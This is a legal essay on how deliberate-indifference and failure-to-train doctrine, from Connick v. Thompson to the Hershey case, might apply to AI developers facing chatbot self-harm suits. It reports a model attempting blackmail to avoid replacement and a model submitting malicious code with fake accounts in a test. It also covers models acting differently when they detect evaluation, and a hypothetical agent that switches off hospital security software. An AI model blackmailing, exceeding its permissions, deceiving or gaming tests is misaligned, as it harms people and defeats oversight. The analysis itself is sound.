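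Prosecutors have a constitutional duty, known as the Brady duty after *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), to hand over evidence that favors the accused. Thompson sued the office of Harry Connick, the district attorney, under Section 1983, and Connick conceded that his staff had breached this duty. The jury rejected the claim that the office had an unconstitutional disclosure policy but found that Connick had been deliberately indifferent to the need to train his prosecutors, and it awarded Thompson $14 million. An appeals court split evenly, which left the award in place. The U.S. Supreme Court then overturned the award by five votes to four.

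### Why four earlier reversals did not count

Justice Clarence Thomas's majority opinion builds on *Canton*, which treated inaction as a policy only if it is a choice. A district attorney who doesn't know that his office's training is failing has not chosen to let it fail. Earlier violations can alert him to the problem, and if he then keeps the same program, a jury can infer that he accepted the consequences. The majority therefore held that a plaintiff must ordinarily show a pattern of similar violations by untrained employees. It left open the possibility of liability for a single incident where the need for training is obvious from the start, but held that this exception did not cover prosecutors, who are trained lawyers.

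Thompson pointed to four convictions that Louisiana courts had overturned in the ten years before his robbery trial because Connick's prosecutors had breached the Brady duty. The majority concluded that these cases could not have put Connick on notice that his staff needed specific training to avoid this particular violation, because none involved blood, a laboratory report or any other physical or scientific evidence.

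That is a narrow idea of similarity. In all four cases, prosecutors from the same office had breached the same duty, and a lawyer who hides a witness's statement may misunderstand that duty in much the same way as one who hides a blood test. The majority did not explain at length why the type of evidence mattered so much, but its reasoning suggests a workable test: whether the earlier violations would have prompted the training that could have prevented the later one.

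Thompson also argued that his own case contained a pattern, because as many as four prosecutors had withheld several pieces of evidence from him. The majority replied that violations occurring at the same time as the one at issue, or after it, cannot give policymakers notice and a chance to change course. It added that no court had found that those other violations took place. The dissenting justices did not dispute the rule about timing, which seems hard to dispute because an official cannot have disregarded a warning that came after the injury.

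### Ginsburg's answer

Ginsburg wrote for the four dissenters and read her opinion from the bench, as SCOTUSblog's *Opinion recap* noted. She pointed out that the text of Section 1983 does not mention patterns, although Congress has required a "pattern or practice" in other statutes. She also thought that, without counting earlier reversals, a jury could find that Connick knew his office had a problem. He had testified that he stopped reading law books and court opinions when he took office in 1974. Federal prosecutors had once indicted him for withholding a laboratory report. He had never disciplined anyone for breaching the Brady duty, and his office's 1987 manual covered it in four sentences. Justice Antonin Scalia, concurring with the majority, objected that the manual appeared after Thompson's trial and had gaps unrelated to Thompson's case.

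Her argument about concealment is harder to answer. A defendant cannot complain about evidence he doesn't know exists, so an office that hides evidence well will have few known violations. Thompson learned of the blood test only by chance. The majority's rule works better for harms that victims notice, such as a beating.

A user who receives abusive replies from a model can see them, but a job applicant whom a model unfairly ranks last may never find out. A developer is often better placed than a district attorney to find hidden failures because it may have searchable logs, although privacy commitments and contracts with business customers can limit what it sees. A pattern requirement would be fairer to victims if courts counted the failures in those logs as well as the ones that led to complaints.

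Ginsburg also described ways for an official to have notice without any pattern. Suppose a district attorney knew that pairing new prosecutors with experienced ones had prevented violations, and then ended the pairing. He would have notice of the risk even before violations returned. A developer that switched off a filter it knew was blocking dangerous replies would be in a similar position.

### How many, how recent, and how well proven

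Courts have not set a minimum number of incidents. In *Hildreth v. Butler* (2020), a prisoner with Parkinson's disease complained that a private medical contractor had let his medication run out. The federal appeals court in Chicago held, over a dissent, that three delays in nineteen months did not show a widespread practice. In *Lucente v. County of Suffolk* (2020), the federal appeals court in New York let women from a Long Island jail take their claim to a jury because they had evidence that one officer had sexually abused many inmates over several years and that supervisors had known and done little.

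A model is more like that one officer than like a large staff. Because its copies are identical, a second failure of the same kind is unlikely to be an unrelated lapse. Engineers can also often rerun a prompt to see how regularly the failure occurs. If they can reproduce it, they already know most of what they would learn from further incidents, so a court should need fewer incidents to find notice than it would for a police force.

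Courts have no fixed rule about how old the earlier incidents can be. The majority in *Connick* rejected the four earlier reversals as evidence of notice because they were dissimilar, and did not object that they were spread over ten years. Older incidents are weaker evidence if the institution has since changed its staff or training. This matters more for AI because a developer may replace a model within months. Someone whose knowledge the law attributes to the institution must also have known about the incidents, which can be hard to determine in a company with separate safety, legal and product teams.

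Plaintiffs often have trouble with proof because a complaint can show that a company heard about a risk without showing that the complaint was true. *Dean v. Wexford Health Sources* (2021) depended partly on this difference. William Dean, an Illinois prisoner with kidney cancer, claimed that a contractor's system for approving outside care had dangerously delayed his treatment. He relied on two reports by court-appointed experts that criticized medical care in the state's prisons. The appeals court in Chicago overturned the jury's verdict against the company on the constitutional claim. The earlier report could show only that the company had been warned, because it was hearsay if used to prove that other prisoners had suffered. The later report came out after the events in Dean's case, so it could not have warned the company in time.

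The same court had been more receptive in *Daniel v. Cook County* (2016), a suit by a detainee with a wrist injury. It held that he could use a U.S. Justice Department report on poor medical care at the Cook County jail as evidence that the problems were real, under the hearsay exception for the findings of official investigations. The report, together with testimony from medical staff and an expert, was enough for a jury to find that the jail's health care had systemic flaws.

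By the same logic, a user's complaint or an entry in a public database of AI incidents would usually be evidence only of notice. The findings of a government investigation could also help prove that the failures happened. Chatbot cases have one advantage over complaints about police, because the conversation normally leaves a transcript. The parties will less often have to argue about what the model wrote, though they may still disagree about whether its replies were wrongful or caused any harm.

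### The ChatGPT self-harm suits as a test

On August 26, 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Seven more suits followed in November, on behalf of six adults and another teenager. Four of the seven had died by suicide (Fortune, 2025). The suits alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that the model was dangerously sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. OpenAI contests the claims. In the Raine case, it responded that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*).

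The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought together twelve suits against OpenAI on February 3, 2026, as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits by late July and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. There were 33 by December 1, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the suits. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI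 argues, a service outside product liability law.

The suits mostly claim strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death, so the plaintiffs do not have to prove deliberate indifference. If they had to, the number 33 would help them less than it appears to.

Coordination lets one judge manage cases that share a question of fact or law, without finding that the cases are similar in the way *Connick* requires. California courts apply the shared-question standard loosely. The plaintiffs' lawyers cited an earlier case in which an appeals court approved coordinating about 600 breast implant suits against several manufacturers with different designs and warnings.

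The number of suits also depends on publicity and on lawyers' decisions. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that these suits were coordinated, used the same counsel and contained large identical passages, so they are not eight independent reports of what the model did. The families' suits are better evidence because they describe different people, but they are still allegations.

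In papers filed with the San Francisco Superior Court, lawyers wrote that all eight original suits against OpenAI concern GPT-4o and harms that arose in or after April 2025. The first suit was not filed until late August, so the plaintiffs mostly cannot use one another's lawsuits to show what OpenAI knew when the harms occurred. They would need evidence that it had learned of similar incidents earlier, perhaps from user complaints or its own monitoring.

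A later plaintiff can show notice much more easily. Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical conversations and romanticized death, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when he expressed suicidal thoughts in late March. By then the Raine suit was seven months old and the court had coordinated twelve cases. OpenAI could dispute every allegation in those cases, but it could not deny having been warned that ChatGPT might fail a suicidal teenager.

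The rule against simultaneous violations could be harsh on victims when a developer releases a model to hundreds of millions of people at once. A police department's failures usually accumulate over years, so earlier harms can serve as notice of later ones. A faulty model could harm a thousand people on its first day, and none of those harms would count as notice of the others. But a developer can change or withdraw a model much faster than a city can retrain its officers, so once it learns of the first day's failures, it has less excuse if they continue into a second week.

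### Which failures are similar

Every plaintiff will want to describe earlier failures broadly, and every developer will want to describe them narrowly. The Habib case could fall under at least four descriptions:

- ChatGPT harms its users.
- ChatGPT responds badly to users who are in a mental health crisis.
- ChatGPT keeps talking with a teenager who has expressed suicidal thoughts, without directing him to effective help.
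- ChatGPT uses Stoic philosophy to make death attractive to a teenager.

The top description is too broad because it would treat a wrong dosage and an insult as the same problem. The bottom one is so narrow that almost nothing would match it. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that "eudaimonia," a Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. It would be odd if OpenAI could disregard a dozen earlier deaths because those conversations didn't involve the same philosophical ideas.

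The test implicit in *Connick* is better because it depends on what an earlier failure would have led a careful developer to change. Amaurie Lacey's family alleges that ChatGPT gave the seventeen-year-old practical advice about a method of suicide, which is different from a conversation about philosophy. A filter for information about methods might have helped Lacey but done nothing for Habib. But if both families are right, a system that recognized suicidal thoughts and changed the course of the conversation might have helped both boys, so the two cases are similar with respect to that safeguard.

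This approach can also connect harms that look different. Some of the original plaintiffs allege delusions but no suicide attempt. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents some of the families, announced two more suits in October by people who say that ChatGPT induced psychosis. The lawyers blame features common to these cases, including memory of intimate details, humanlike warmth, excessive agreement and a tendency to prolong conversations. If evidence showed that excessive agreement produced both the delusions and the encouragement of suicide, a warning about one would also be a warning about the other. Without that evidence, the shared features prove little, because they are also present in millions of harmless conversations.

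Other suits against OpenAI are less similar to the self-harm suits. In one over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, the company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In another, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to taper off the epilepsy medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Better handling of suicidal users would probably not have helped her, so the self-harm suits would be poor evidence of notice in her case.

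At least one judge has made a similar distinction. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a wrongful death suit against OpenAI in favor of the state proceedings. According to the Daily Journal, he reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others. He was deciding whether the state cases would resolve the federal one, so his ruling only indirectly supports a rule about patterns of earlier harms.

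### Whether an earlier model's failures count

A police department keeps much the same training program as its officers change, but an AI developer may replace the model and the training data together. If the new version has different weights, the developer can argue that the old version's failures were those of a different product.

The argument that an earlier model's failures give no notice about a later model is strong if the plaintiff complains about a quirk of one model, but much weaker if the complaint is about safety practices that stayed the same. Suppose one version gives dangerous advice whenever a user writes in a certain dialect, and the next version, trained on better data, does not. The developer could learn little about any new harm from the old failures. But if the developer had tested the first version only on short conversations, learned that it failed in long ones, and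 then tested the next version the same way, it would have notice of a gap in its testing, however much the weights had changed.

A developer's comparisons of its own model versions can also be evidence. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* reported results from more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm. An updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91 percent of them, compared with 77 percent for the previous GPT-5. These results show that OpenAI regarded the risk as continuing from one version to the next and could measure it. They also show that it was working on the problem, which would help its defense. A court would then have to decide whether that work was an adequate response, and earlier failures would still be evidence of what OpenAI knew when it chose that response.

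### A million people and a tiny rate

In the same publication, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and the two groups may overlap. The company cautioned that these estimates could change because such conversations are rare and hard to measure.

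ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, and 0.15 percent of that is 1.2 million people. The plaintiffs' lawyers cited an August 2025 figure of 700 million, which gives 1.05 million. They also put weekly users in the United States at 67.7 million, so about 100,000 Americans a week would show such signs if their rate matches the average.

OpenAI's published estimate that 1.2 million people showed signs of being in danger is good evidence that it knew of a risk. The company cannot plausibly claim that it did not expect suicidal people to use its model. But the estimate does not cover how the model treated them. The model might have directed every one of them to help, and many would have been suicidal without ever using a chatbot.

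Estimating the number of failures also requires the share of these people who receive a harmful reply, which is not public. The updated model failed 9 percent of test conversations, but OpenAI chose those conversations for their difficulty, and ordinary conversations should go wrong less often. Applying the 9 percent rate to all 1.2 million people gives 108,000 people a week, which would probably overstate the number. The table below uses invented failure rates to compare ChatGPT with a small companion app, assuming that the same share of users is at risk on both.

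| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 800 million | 100,000 |
| Users with signs of suicidal planning (0.15 percent) | 1.2 million | 150 |
| Assumed share of them who receive a harmful reply | 0.1 percent | 4 percent |
| People who receive a harmful reply each week | 1,200 | 6 |

The large developer harms 200 times as many people as the small one, but a suicidal user is 40 times as likely to get a harmful reply from the small one. If courts counted only incidents, the large developer would always have a pattern of harm, while the small one might go months without one despite much worse safety practices.

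Courts have faced this problem with police departments. In *Peterson v. City of Fort Worth* (2009), the federal appeals court that covers Texas held that 27 complaints of excessive force over about four years did not show a pattern, partly because the plaintiffs had not shown how many arrests the department made in that time. Complaints have to be compared with arrests because those are the occasions on which officers might use excessive force. For the same reason, a developer should not be able to divide its failures by all 800 million users, most of whom are asking about things like recipes or homework. In the example, 1,200 failures are 0.00015 percent of all users but 0.1 percent of the people for whom the safeguard exists.

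Scalia objected to Thompson's case on similar grounds, writing that Thompson's theory would replace the Monell rule with the "Law of Large Numbers," because prosecutors who handle enough trials are bound to make every kind of mistake. His objection is even stronger for a model that has billions of conversations. If a developer were deliberately indifferent whenever it knew that some failures were inevitable, it would be liable for nearly all of them, and the standard would be close to strict liability.

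Knowing that a particular kind of mistake happens 1,200 times a week is still different from knowing that mistakes must happen somewhere, because the developer can examine those conversations for a common cause. If most of them involve a safeguard that stops working late in long conversations, even a failure rate of 0.1 percent could be evidence of a deficient practice. The failures might instead be unavoidable errors in a carefully designed system if the developer finds no common cause and no safeguard that would do better.

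Plaintiffs will find it hard to tell these situations apart from outside the company. The number of arrests in a city is often a public record, but only the developer can count its model's conversations with suicidal users and work out what share went wrong. Unless the developer publishes those figures or a court orders it to hand them over, a plaintiff with dozens of similar complaints may still be unable to supply the comparison that the court in *Peterson* wanted.

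## Notice from an obvious risk without earlier harms

If a plaintiff always had to prove earlier violations, the first person injured by a dangerous practice could never win. The *Canton* majority addressed this problem in a footnote, using the example of a city that gives its police officers guns, knows they will have to arrest fleeing suspects, and never teaches them when the Constitution allows them to shoot. The Supreme Court had already ruled in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) that police may not use deadly force on a fleeing suspect unless they have good reason to believe he is dangerous. A new recruit is unlikely to know that rule, so an officer will probably shoot someone unlawfully eventually, and the city can foresee this before it happens.

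Under single-incident liability, a city can be liable for failing to train its employees, even without a pattern of earlier violations, if the need for training was obvious. This kind of liability may matter more for AI developers than it has for cities, since new models can cause unprecedented harms.

### How *Connick* narrowed the example

John Thompson, whose prosecutors had hidden a blood test, argued that his case resembled the one in the footnote. Prosecutors are certain to come across evidence that favors defendants, and Connick's office had taught them little about their duty to disclose it. The majority disagreed because lawyers, unlike police recruits, arrive with legal training. They have usually passed a bar exam, and they risk professional discipline if they break the rules. A district attorney may therefore assume that his staff know their basic duties or can look them up, unless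 something happens to suggest otherwise.

Ginsburg doubted that this assumption fit the facts. One of Thompson's prosecutors did not recall covering the Brady duty in his criminal procedure class, and most law schools did not require students to take that subject. A law degree is some evidence of what a person knows, but an employer can easily check that knowledge directly.

The majority also relied on the fact that Thompson's prosecutors knew the general duty. Thompson complained that nobody had taught them how it applied to particular kinds of evidence, such as laboratory reports. The majority thought their position was very different from that of an armed officer who knows nothing about the limits on deadly force. It warned courts against asking only whether employees had been trained on the exact scenario in the plaintiff's case.

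Together with *Board of County Commissioners v. Brown* (1997), an earlier case about a sheriff's careless hiring, *Connick* leaves a test with three parts:

- Employees will face the situation repeatedly in the normal course of their work.
- If they face it unprepared, a violation is highly predictable.
- They have no other means of coping with it, such as a professional education.

### A leafleter outside a rock concert

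Judges disagree about how strictly to apply this test, and a recent Louisiana case has divided them sharply. On February 28, 2020, Richard Hershey went to an arena in Bossier City to hand out leaflets about Christian vegetarianism to people arriving for a Christian rock concert. The city owns the arena, and a private company runs it.

In October 2025, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, decided *Richard Hershey v. City of Bossier City*. The judges had to accept Hershey's allegations as true at that stage. He alleged that two city officers and three security guards approached him and threatened to arrest him if he kept handing out literature. One officer told him that he was on private property. The officers did not stop someone else nearby who was handing out cards for an internet radio station. When Hershey asked about this, a guard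 replied that the arena had not approved his literature.

He sued the officers, the guards and the city. He alleged that the city had never taught its officers that the arena's grounds were public property or that people had free speech rights there. He did not allege any earlier incident, so his claim against the city depended on single-incident liability. A trial judge dismissed the whole case. On appeal, each of the three judges wrote separately and reached a different combination of results.

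| Judge | Claims against the officers | Claim against the city |
|---|---|---|
| James Ho | Dismiss | Allow |
| James Dennis | Allow | Allow |
| Priscilla Richman | Dismiss | Dismiss |

Ho, whose votes decided both issues, thought the violation was obvious. But to overcome the officers' qualified immunity, Fifth Circuit precedent required Hershey to find an earlier decision with materially identical facts. He could not, so Ho reluctantly accepted their immunity. On the claim against the city, Ho followed a precedent that lets courts infer deliberate indifference when policymakers provide "no training whatsoever" on the relevant duty. Hershey's lawyer had agreed at oral argument that the officers received "literally zero training" on the First Amendment.

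Richman read the complaint as alleging a failure to train in one limited area. According to the City of Bossier City's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, she reasoned that officers were unlikely to repeatedly encounter people paid to distribute literature outside large, ticketed events. She also warned that many plaintiffs could define the missing training so narrowly that any gap would look like a complete failure.

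In December 2025 the full court voted 10–7 against rehearing the case. Judge Andrew Oldham, writing for the seven, predicted that plaintiffs would now need to allege only that officers lacked training for the situation at hand, even if the risk beforehand had been "infinitesimal."

In May 2026, the city asked the U.S. Supreme Court to take the case (petition No. 25-1323). Three states, an association of municipal lawyers and a police association also filed briefs. The Supreme Court's docket, *City of Bossier City, Louisiana, Petitioner v. Richard Hershey, et al* (2026), listed no ruling as of August 3, 2026, and its last entry was Hershey's opposition, filed on July 29. Hershey also has a linked petition about the officers' immunity, docketed on June 16 according to the Supreme Court's *Richard Hershey, Petitioner v. City of Bossier City, Louisiana, et al* (2026). The appeals court's decision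 lets his claim against the city continue, but no court has found the city deliberately indifferent.

### Whether the right must be clearly established

The City of Bossier City argues that it can't have ignored an obvious risk of violating the Constitution if the law was unclear. It points out that courts have disagreed about whether the grounds of a public arena are open to free expression, especially during a private event. It also cites decisions from three other appeals courts that require a clearly established right in failure-to-train cases. One of those courts reasoned that a city cannot deliberately shirk a duty unless the duty is clear.

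Hershey (2026), in *Brief in Opposition*, replied that this confuses the city's liability with an officer's immunity. In *Owen v. City of Independence* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a city cannot escape liability by showing that it acted in good faith before the law was settled. The justices thought it unfair to make an official pay personally for a violation he could not foresee, but did not have the same concern about public funds. Hershey also argued that the violation was clear because, whatever the status of the sidewalk, officers may not remove one speaker for his viewpoint and leave another alone. He added that any confusion among officers about where people could speak was all the more reason to train them.

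The city's argument is persuasive when a well-advised lawyer could not have answered the legal question. The city in *Owen* had itself dismissed its police chief without a hearing, so the justices did not have to decide whether it had disregarded a risk that employees would break the law. But the city's argument goes too far if it means that a plaintiff must find an earlier case with nearly identical facts. An outrageous act may lack a precedent because few officials have been reckless enough to try it. Ho's opinion shows the problem, since he thought the violation obvious and still had to grant immunity.

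For AI developers, this dispute would matter most for harms that existing law does not clearly prohibit. Developers don't need a court ruling to know that a model should not steal money or break into a stranger's computer. But a companion app that makes a lonely adult dependent on it may not violate any settled duty. If courts required a clear duty, the app's developer could avoid liability even if it had predicted the harm exactly. It would be better to treat uncertainty about the law separately from uncertainty about what the model will do.

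### Whether training must be completely absent

The petition's second question is whether a plaintiff must allege a complete lack of training on the constitutional right. The City of Bossier City contends that the appeals court let Hershey use the facts of his own case to identify the one lesson the officers had missed. If that were enough, the exception for obvious risks would apply so often that plaintiffs would rarely need to show earlier violations.

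Ho and Dennis sometimes wrote that the officers had no First Amendment training at all, and sometimes that they had none about the First Amendment in this particular park. The broader description is a much stronger basis for liability. Police meet protesters, preachers and leafleters regularly, and an officer who has never learned that they have rights is likely to violate those rights eventually. If it turns out that the officers had a general course on free speech that left out arena sidewalks, Hershey's claim would look much more like Thompson's.

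Richman's approach has a similar weakness, but in the opposite direction. She was right that plaintiffs can define missing training too narrowly, but she also defined the recurring situation narrowly. Few officers will regularly meet a paid leafleter outside a ticketed concert, but many will meet someone speaking in a public place. Courts need to describe the training and the situation at the same level of detail so that the choice of description doesn't settle the case before they consider the risk.

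### A more predictable danger

*Thao v. Grady County* (2025), a case in the federal appeals court that covers Oklahoma, concerned a suicide in jail, which fits the single-incident test better than an argument over leaflets does. Suicide has long been a leading cause of death in American jails, so officials can know of the danger before anyone dies in their own jail. Staff regularly admit people who are frightened, intoxicated or withdrawing from drugs. Guards have no professional education comparable to a prosecutor's, and someone locked in a cell cannot go elsewhere for help.

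In *Woodward v. Correctional Medical Services* (2004), the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld a verdict against a private contractor at an Illinois jail, even though no inmate had previously killed himself there during its contract. The court wrote that the company did not get a "one free suicide" pass. The company had written procedures for identifying suicidal inmates, but there was evidence that its staff routinely ignored them.

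The same reasoning would apply to a new companion chatbot. Its developer may have received no complaints and have only a few thousand users, but it can be confident that some of them will talk about killing themselves. If the developer releases the chatbot without checking how it responds to those users, it could hardly claim that the first bad response was unexpected. *Woodward* also suggests that a written safety policy would be a poor defense if nobody at the company followed it.

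### A harm that no AI model has caused before

Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent to move patient records to a new system. A security program blocks the transfer, so the agent switches it off. The program also carries alarms from the intensive care unit, and without them a patient dies. If no agent has killed anyone in this way before, the family cannot show a pattern of similar harms. A rule that required such a pattern would also excuse the developer for the first larger disaster, such as an agent disabling a power grid, because nothing like it had happened before.

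The family could easily show that the situation recurs, because agents constantly run into blocked permissions and broken programs. It would be harder to prove that the agent's response was highly predictable. Models commonly find ways around obstacles, and developers train them to do so because users want finished work, but a developer could know this without knowing that an agent will disable security software. The family would probably need evidence that the developer had seen something similar in testing or read about it elsewhere.

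The single-incident test is also badly suited to unlikely disasters because it does not separately account for the severity of the harm. If a developer estimates a 1 percent chance that its model will cause a thousand deaths, those deaths are not highly predictable, yet most people would expect the developer to take precautions. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, defines recklessness in a way that suits such cases better. A person who knows of a danger, or of facts that make it obvious, is reckless if a precaution would be so easy relative to the size of the risk that failing to take it shows indifference. A court using that definition could hold a developer liable for ignoring an easy safeguard against an unlikely catastrophe.

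### Test results as notice

A police academy might run a simulation in which forty of a hundred recruits fire blanks at an unarmed actor. The simulation violates nobody's rights. But if the chief sees the results and puts the recruits on patrol the next day with real guns and no further training, he knows that some of them will probably shoot unarmed people.

A developer's test results can also provide notice. They can give the same warning as a pattern of violations, although they are not such a pattern in *Connick*'s sense because the victims are simulated. If the developer has seen the results, a plaintiff can argue that it knew of the risk and does not also have to prove that the risk was obvious. The plaintiff may have better evidence than Thompson did, since the developer tested the same model that later caused the harm.

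System cards sometimes contain results of this kind. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a fictional scenario in which the model worked as an office assistant and could read emails suggesting that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model attempted blackmail in 84 percent of runs, even when the emails described its replacement as more capable and sharing its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model with few other options.

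If Claude Opus 4 had later blackmailed a real engineer, Anthropic could not have claimed that nobody had imagined it. It could still have argued that the violation was not highly predictable, because real offices rarely combine the circumstances in the test. The 84 percent figure is the rate of blackmail within that elaborate setup, so a court would also need to know how often similar conditions arise in real use.

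Not every warning in a system card should count as notice. A statement that a model "may produce harmful content" gives a developer little reason to make any specific change, but a measured result gives one if it identifies the conduct and the conditions that produce it. Courts would also have to avoid treating a long, candid system card as an admission of fault, because that would give developers a reason to test less.

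### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cybersecurity test in July. The model also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to the institute, no harm resulted.

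When the institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, the rate of attacks did not fall. Yet when staff asked the model about such an attack separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful.

The replays show that a model can give the right answer about an act and still carry it out. This undermines an argument that a developer might take from *Connick*, that its model, like a prosecutor, already knows the rules because its training data include laws, court decisions and a great deal of writing about ethics. The majority's confidence in prosecutors depended on lawyers usually acting on what they know, partly because they could lose their licenses if they don't. A developer that tests only a model's answers to questions about right and wrong learns little about what the model will do as an agent.

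Anthropic's own review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty," which would make it hard for the company to dismiss the incident as harmless confusion. If the same model later deceived another software maintainer in a similar way, the victim could point to a specific warning. But the test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, so the result is much stronger evidence about the model supplied to customers without those safeguards than about a version that has them.

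The incident might also give notice to the tester. An institute that connects a model to the internet and removes its safeguards has some reason to expect that the model could affect strangers, and much more reason after July 2026. The comparison with an armed officer is in some ways closer for the tester than for the developer, because the tester decides what equipment the model has on a particular day.

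### A warning about the tests themselves

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gave Anthropic a more general warning on October 20, 2026. It had reviewed the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

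Anthropic could use this review in its defense. A catastrophe was hardly highly predictable if an outside expert who had seen unpublished material also thought the risk was low. Unlike the July test, the review also does not identify a particular failure, and a general doubt about a company's methods would probably be too vague to count as notice of a specific harm.

The review identifies a condition on the reassurance: if the models are safe mainly because their capabilities are limited, the reassurance weakens with each more capable model. Suppose a developer received such a review, released a much stronger model a year later and relied on the same methods to conclude that it was safe. The developer would know that an expert had doubted whether those methods could detect the danger. A plaintiff would have a good argument that the developer had disregarded a known gap in its testing, even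 without evidence that anyone had foreseen the exact accident.

The public version of Anthropic's report also left out some examples. METR saw them and concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A plaintiff who relied only on published documents could therefore underestimate what the developer knew.

### Behavior that nobody predicted

The single-incident test cannot establish indifference to a harm that nobody foresaw. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, the model gave harmful or disturbing answers about 20 percent of the time, including some in favor of AI enslaving humans. A company that had trained a model this way a year earlier, perhaps through carelessness,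 could not fairly have been called indifferent to this outcome.

After the paper appeared, the same company would have had much less excuse. Published research can turn an unforeseeable harm into an obvious one within months, so a court would have to establish what people in the field knew on the day of release. This is difficult because a failure often looks easy to predict once someone has explained it.

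A plaintiff could not prove notice by arguing that every developer knows its models sometimes behave unpredictably. Scalia's objection in Connick v. Thompson applies here too, because such general knowledge would cover any accident. Deliberate indifference therefore leaves the first victim of a new kind of failure without compensation, and it would be dishonest to fix this by stretching the meaning of "obvious".

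### Tests that do not match real use

A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. It may cause harm only in a contrived scenario, or behave well only because it sees signs of a test. *Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, compared with 6.5 percent of those in which it stated that it was being evaluated. These statements may not reveal what caused the behavior, but the gap is large enough to make a low failure rate in testing hard to trust.

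The same difficulty arises in the UK AI Security Institute's replays, where newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but stated more often that they were in a test. Anthropic may have fixed much of the problem, or the newer models may be better at recognizing tests. A court would be wrong to treat the lower rate as proof of safety, or to assume that the models would attack in ordinary use, because there is no direct evidence for either conclusion.

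It would be reasonable to give a test result more weight when the test resembles the model's intended use. A failure during an ordinary office task should count for more than one that required weeks of adversarial prompting. Developers can make their evidence more useful by removing signs that the model is being tested, checking whether the failures persist, and comparing the results with real incidents.

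### A developer that does some testing

A rule that imposed liability only for a complete lack of training would be very lenient if courts applied it to developers' tests. Large developers all do some testing, so almost none would be liable for a first incident. A developer could run hundreds of tests of whether its model writes malware, never check what it does with access to a bank account, and still claim that it had not completely failed to test.

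A developer that tests for a risk and finds no failures has not ignored the risk, but it has not ruled out a large amount of harm either. If it runs a scenario 300 times without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1 percent, using the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a model that meets the situation a million times would fail about 10,000 times.

The opposite rule would be no better, because after any accident an expert could think of a test that would have caught the problem. Courts could avoid both extremes by looking at the main kinds of work for which the developer released the model. If a developer sells a model as an agent that can make payments, unauthorized payments are an obvious risk to test for. Even hundreds of tests in which the model only answers questions about banking would not cover that risk.

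## Whose knowledge counts as the institution's knowledge

A test result or complaint gives an institution notice only if it reaches someone whose knowledge the law attributes to the institution. If a jailer knows that a cell door doesn't lock but the sheriff has never heard about it, whether the county "knows" depends on the rule the court applies. Courts use different rules for cities, schools and companies.

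### Cities and the final policymaker

In May 1977, two deputy sheriffs went to Bertold Pembaur's medical clinic in Cincinnati to detain two of his employees, who had failed to appear before a grand jury. Pembaur barred the door. An assistant prosecutor called the county prosecutor, who gave the order to "go in and get" the witnesses. City police then chopped down the door with an axe, without a search warrant.

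In *Pembaur v. City of Cincinnati* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the county could be liable for a single decision by its prosecutor because he had the final word on the matter. Discretion alone would not have been enough. The justices gave the example of a sheriff who may hire and fire his own staff while another body sets the county's employment policy. If he fires someone unlawfully, the firing does not count as county policy.

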